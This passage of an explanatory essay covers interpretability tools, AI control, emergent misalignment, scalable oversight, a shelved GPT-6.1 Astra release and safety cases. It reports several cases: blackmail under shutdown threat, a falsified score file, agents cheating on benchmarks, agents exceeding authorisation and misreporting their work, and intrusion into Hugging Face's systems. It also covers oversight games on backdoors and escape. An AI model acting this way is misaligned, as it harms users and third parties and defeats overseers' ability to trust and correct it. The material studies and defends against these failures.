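*W* is the model's own conversion from final activity to words, *norm* rescales the activity, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words the current activity would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. Averaging separates concepts the model could generally put into words from those that affect the output only in one context.

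Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the patterns that the lens finds. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the J-space, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In another test, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China, so all four tasks used the same representation.

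According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity and rarely contains more than a few dozen concepts at once. When the researchers removed it, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero.

The lens has also exposed behaviour that a test had missed. In an artificial scenario, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The model never threatened blackmail, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. The scenario tested a tendency rather than a capability, but a test could miss a hidden capability in a similar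 way.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicates the work's core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and finds the evidence for a kind of working memory convincing. He trusts the blackmail result less, because suppressing the pattern for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write that word, and what it writes affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect.

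Much of what a model can do never appears in the lens. Language models count the characters in a line to predict where it will end, but in the same commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache note that this count stays out of the J-space unless a task explicitly requires it. An auditor who saw no counting there would wrongly conclude that the model could not count. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers.

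### Models trained to be easier to read

Developers can train a model to have connections that are easier to trace, rather than trying to untangle a finished one. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) describes language models trained so that most of their weights are zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections.

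*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) then looks for the parts of the model that each of several simple tasks requires. It fixes parts at their average activity, so that they no longer carry information about the current text, and keeps only those the task needs. The remaining circuit is often simple enough to draw on a whiteboard, down to single neurons. These circuits also describe how the model does a task in general, while an attribution graph covers one prompt.

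Sparser weights make a model easier to read but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In their post on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they call such models extremely expensive to train and run, and say it is unlikely that anyone will ever train a leading model this way. They also have preliminary results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones, which would be more useful for safety.

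A readable circuit may not show everything its parts do. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* notes that a component may do different jobs on different inputs, and tests whether researchers can understand single weights across all the training data. Explaining a neuron's role in one task would not show what else it does.

### How much interpretability can achieve

Amodei hopes for something like a brain scan, a check-up that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including deception and power-seeking, and to show a model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. In April 2025 he said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but feared that extremely powerful AI could arrive first.

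His evidence included an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but those teams knew there was a flaw to find, while an auditor of a new model doesn't know whether there is one and has to decide when to stop looking.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour arises from countless weak interactions. Meteorologists do not predict storms by tracking individual molecules. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph. Any explanation short enough to understand would leave out unusual cases,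 which are often the dangerous ones.

This is a strong objection to the hope of explaining a whole model, but investigators often have narrower questions. Researchers did not need to understand the other nine tenths of a model's activity to find out whether it suspected that the blackmail scenario was staged. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Summarizing the five-digit adder as "it adds column by column and carries" would have left out the sums it got wrong.

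Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to interpretability's poor record. One method for highlighting the parts of an image that a model relied on gave similar results when researchers randomised some of the model's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of sentences. A months-long DeepMind study of the Chinchilla model found neurons that seemed responsible for a task, but they explained less when the task's format changed slightly.

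In March 2025, DeepMind's researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results. The autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The researchers have since turned to more pragmatic goals. Nanda still considers sparse autoencoders useful but limited, and expects the J-lens to be similar. He wants to use the J-lens on Google's Gemini models, mainly to suggest explanations when a model does something strange. Investigators can then test those explanations in other ways.

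Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from patterns across many neurons, which researchers can read and adjust without working out the underlying circuits. The J-lens is a step in that direction, since it identifies what information a model is using but not how the model computed it. Their claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" now looks too harsh. In one case from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model falsified a score file, and the lens showed "manipulation" while the model was writing the false values.

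Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues the opposite. Goodfire develops interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It argues that biologists have made great progress on complex systems with imperfect measurements, while AI researchers can read every weight and repeat any experiment. AI researchers have also found orderly structure inside models. For example, the activity of one genomics model reflects a species' place on the tree of life. The field is small, with fewer than 150 full-time researchers by Goodfire's estimate, and AI could automate much of the work. Goodfire accepts that success is not guaranteed.

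Perfect access to a model makes explanations easier to test, but researchers still have to find the right explanations in a model with billions of weights. Automation may help. *ADAG* groups the parts of an attribution graph and describes them without human help, but its test case was the question about state capitals, and people had already worked out how the model answers it. A harder test would be to find a mechanism that nobody expected.

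### Certifying that an ability is absent

The value of a clean scan depends on how likely the scan was to detect a dangerous ability if the model had one. Suppose a scan never raises false alarms, and there is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous ability. If the scan detects 90% of such abilities, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%. If it detects only 3%, roughly the share of concepts Anthropic may have found in Claude 3 Sonnet, the chance falls only to 9.7%. Researchers probably find common concepts first, so the detection rate could be higher for some dangers and lower for obscure ones.

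Nobody knows what share of a leading model's abilities interpretability methods can find. Researchers can estimate it by training abilities into a model and counting how many a method finds, but abilities that arise unplanned may look different inside the model. Finding a concept in a model does not show that the model has the related ability. For example, a model can represent the idea of a computer virus without being able to write one. A dangerous ability may also depend on a combination of ordinary features, none of which looks dangerous.

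Researchers have come closest to certifying a model's behaviour with very small models. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* reports a full verification of a transformer trained only to add whole numbers. Correct addition can be defined exactly, so the researchers could check the model's algorithm against that definition, including for rare carries. There is no such specification for hacking or persuasion, and a leading model can use these abilities in an unlimited range of situations and with tools its developers never tried.

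No method can yet certify that a leading model lacks a capability. Nanda does not expect the J-lens to flag everything important, and says that basically no existing technique does. Positive findings are much more useful, because if a scan suggests that a model recognised a test or held back an ability, evaluators can try to draw the ability out.

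## What growth by training means for control

Control is people's ability to make a system do what they intend, and to correct or stop it when it does not. Engineers can compare ordinary software with a written specification before anyone runs it, but they cannot do this for a leading AI model because interpretability methods explain only parts of it. Developers therefore have to infer how a model will behave in new situations from its behavior in training and tests.

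### From growth to weak control

The argument that grown systems are hard to control has three premises:

1. Nobody wrote the mechanism inside a trained model, so there is no specification to check it against.
2. Training selects for good behaviour only on the cases it includes.
3. Several different internal tendencies can produce the same behaviour on those cases.

It follows that good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour on new cases.

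Suppose a model earns a reward whenever a human rater presses a thumbs-up button, and raters press it only when an answer makes them happy. A model that aims to make raters happy will earn the same rewards as one that aims to get the button pressed. The two will behave differently only in a new situation, such as one where the model can press the button itself.

Many different rules can fit even a large set of training cases. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe every situation a model can meet, which makes 1,024 possible situations. The model must either act or wait in each, and training covers 1,000 of them. Because the model could do either in each of the remaining 24, 2²⁴ rules, or about 17 million, fit the training perfectly. Training often favours simple rules, which helps explain why models usually answer new questions sensibly. But simplicity can't be used to predict which aim the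 model learns in the thumbs-up example, because both aims are about equally simple.

The conclusion is modest, since a system can be reliable without a guarantee. If a model behaves well on all of 3,000 randomly chosen new cases, we can be 95% confident that it will fail less than 0.1% of the time, provided that people use it in similar situations. The argument matters most when a model is used in situations unlike its tests, or when even rare failures would do serious damage.

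### Two opposite conclusions

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Lawfare, which quotes this claim, identifies the fact that AI systems are grown through training as one of their core reasons. They see losing control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

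This conclusion needs further premises. The unintended tendencies have to be incompatible with human survival, not just odd. The system also has to be capable enough to defeat everyone who opposes it, and people have to fail to notice and correct the problem in time. AI systems are likely to have unintended tendencies because they are grown, but we can't infer from this what those tendencies will be.

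Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose own work critics say will destroy the world, object that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. This is a good objection to the book's certainty. But nobody has observed a superintelligence, so optimistic forecasts also have to rely partly on theory.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in "AI is easy to control" that developers can read and adjust every weight in a model, which no one can do with a person. Byrnes (2023), a much more pessimistic researcher, reports in a reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%.

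Access to the weights helps developers control a model, but they still need to know which weights to change and in which direction. Gradient descent can calculate this only for behaviour that somebody can score. If graders cannot tell an honest answer from a convincing false one, training will adjust the weights towards convincing answers as precisely as it would have adjusted them towards honest ones.

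Belrose and Pope show that developers have great power over behaviour they can score, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry mainly about behaviour developers can't score. Whether control over the first kind extends to the second depends on how training generalises, which researchers can test on existing models.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. In unrelated conversations, the model then produced answers that defended the enslavement of humans by AI and suggested violence against husbands. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*, Pulzo's press report on the study's publication in *Nature*, the original GPT-4o gave no harmful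 answers in their tests, while the fine-tuned version gave them 20% of the time and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave them 50% of the time.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The wrong answers in each field made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

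To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning. The feature that most strongly controlled the misalignment, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in open models by amplifying single features, and traced such features to web texts about villains and domination.

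Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious characters because imitating them makes bad advice more likely. This illustrates the third premise, since "give bad advice about cars" and "act like a villain" both fit the training examples.

Later studies have confirmed the effect, but its size varies.

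- *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured misalignment in 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning in medicine, finance and sports.
- *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that insecure code raised GPT-4o's score for deception by 23.1 percentage points, but cites another study that found no emergent misalignment in the open model Qwen3-32B. Models that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more.
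- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is uneven across questions. A model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

The percentages are not directly comparable, because researchers used different questions and graders. The experiments also mostly use deliberately bad data. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. In a more realistic experiment, they rewarded models for cheating on real coding tasks. This narrow training had the unintended effect of making the models more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it did not make them broadly malicious.

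### Repairing failures by training

Good behaviour can generalise from a few examples too. Wang and colleagues took the model that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead removed nearly all of the broad misalignment, lowering the score to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

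Good training data can also hide misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on a mixture of insecure code and examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The models looked aligned on standard tests, but the misalignment returned when instructions set up a coding context. This happened more often when insecure code made up a larger share of the training data. A developer who tested the models only in ordinary conversation would have thought the mixture was safe.

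The most extensive test of targeted repair comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had teams of five AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, work on ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false belief. Each agent proposes a training method, applies it to a small model for about 30 minutes, sees the model's scores on several benchmarks and tries again, for up to 48 hours. On each benchmark, the share of the possible improvement achieved is

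closed = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1. The agents try to maximise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks. Shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent can't make up for failure on one benchmark by excelling on the others.

For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every case, to automated audits with open-ended conversations. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

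But the repairs were incomplete. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. Training on a single benchmark did not generalise, as we would expect if several tendencies can fit a narrow set of cases. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks.

They compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The study's researchers also caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score.

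In an early trial on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 created about 2,400 training examples for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

These results support Belrose and Pope's optimism about failures that people can already define and measure. For other failures, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated researchers could produce convincing work with a serious error that neither people nor other agents notice, because much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had succeeded.

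### Supervising a system with uneven abilities

A human supervisor may be worse than an AI system at some parts of a job and better at others. A lawyer might know less case law than an AI assistant but better understand what the client wants. The lawyer can easily reject a letter that misstates the client's wishes, but may need help to spot a misleading account of the precedents. Comparing their average abilities would not show which parts of the work the lawyer can supervise.

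*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The paper studies this problem with a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. Non-experts, who know less than the model, try to get correct answers with its help. Experts, who know more than the model, provide the standard for judging those answers but don't help produce them.

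In the experiment, people who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model alone or people without it. They apparently used its knowledge while rejecting some of its mistakes. This is encouraging, but the model was not trying to deceive them. Sandwiching is also harder with a jagged system, which may outperform the experts on one part of a task and do worse than the non-experts on another. Where the system surpasses every expert, nobody can provide the standard for judging the results.

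Debate is a method meant to work even then. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. If one defends a false conclusion with a 1,000-step argument, the judge cannot check every step, but the opponent can point to the faulty one, and the judge has to check only that step. According to *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, the method assumes that refuting a lie is easier than misleading the judge. The assumption fails if the judge cannot understand the faulty step, or if the argument is so tangled that the honest debater cannot find the fault.

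*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. Language models played four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping. In each game, each model got one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, and the chess formula converts the difference between the two sides' ratings into the overseer's chance of winning. The paper uses the models' Arena ratings to measure general ability. It then estimates how often oversight would succeed against an opponent whose general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's, a gap at which Arena's voters would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time.

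| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group of six | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap grows. Debate looks best, but its 51.7% success rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

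The games differ because general ability helps the two sides by different amounts. More capable models were better judges of debates but no better at winning them. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attackers more than the overseers. More capable attackers wrote more working backdoors, but a working backdoor was no more likely to escape notice. We therefore need to measure both sides' abilities at the particular task, not just the gap in their general ability, to tell whether oversight will work.

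The estimates assume the best use of intermediate systems. A trusted model can oversee a slightly stronger one, and once people trust that model, it can oversee a stronger one still. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and each point of general ability adds one point to either side's game rating. Against an opponent 400 points more capable, the overseer wins 50% of the time. With one intermediate system, each step has a 76% chance of success, so both succeed 58% of the time. With three, each step has an 85% chance, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. Without the overseer's initial advantage, adding one intermediate system would lower the chance of success from 9% to 6%. Intermediate systems help only if the task favours the overseer, and each extra step is another chance to fail.

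Engels and colleagues also calculate how long control would last if such handovers continued. If each has an independent 1% chance of causing a permanent loss of control, the chance of keeping control falls to half after 69 handovers. But their success rates come from simple games between models that are now old, with the opponents instructed to deceive. The results are useful for comparing kinds of oversight, but not for forecasting how often people will lose control of real systems.

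### Capability without restraint: GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to handle complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends) reports that the model also sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

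At the same time, it had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The argument from growth suggests a possible explanation. Training that rewards an agent for finishing difficult tasks can reward persistence whether or not the agent stays within its limits, unless the training cases include limits that matter and penalise the agent for crossing them. OpenAI had not established the cause when it announced the decision.

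Earlier models had shown the same problem. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other organisations rely on. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

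The press reports do not give failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how much worse it was than its predecessor. But the case shows that a model can become more capable while getting worse at staying within its limits. Control also worked in this case, because OpenAI found the problem before release and withheld the model.

### Safety cases

Some researchers want AI developers to justify decisions about training and release with safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, which would cover training and use inside the company.

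The developer of an agent like GPT-6.1 Astra might mainly claim that it causes serious harm by exceeding its authority in fewer than one task in 10,000. To support this by testing alone, the developer would need about 30,000 representative tasks without a failure. If monitoring reliably stops 90% of such failures before they cause harm, the claim allows the agent itself to fail in one task in 1,000, and about 3,000 tasks without a failure are enough. But the developer must also show that monitoring does stop 90% of failures and that staff can act in time. When a different OpenAI model broke its restrictions during training on 20 September, monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint.

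A safety case makes developers state what they are relying on in the absence of a specification of the model's mechanism, so reviewers can challenge each part. The tests in *Conditional misalignment*, for example, would support a claim about ordinary conversation but not one about coding. Reviewers must still be able to judge the evidence, and on abilities where the system surpasses them, they may need the same scalable oversight methods whose reliability is in question.
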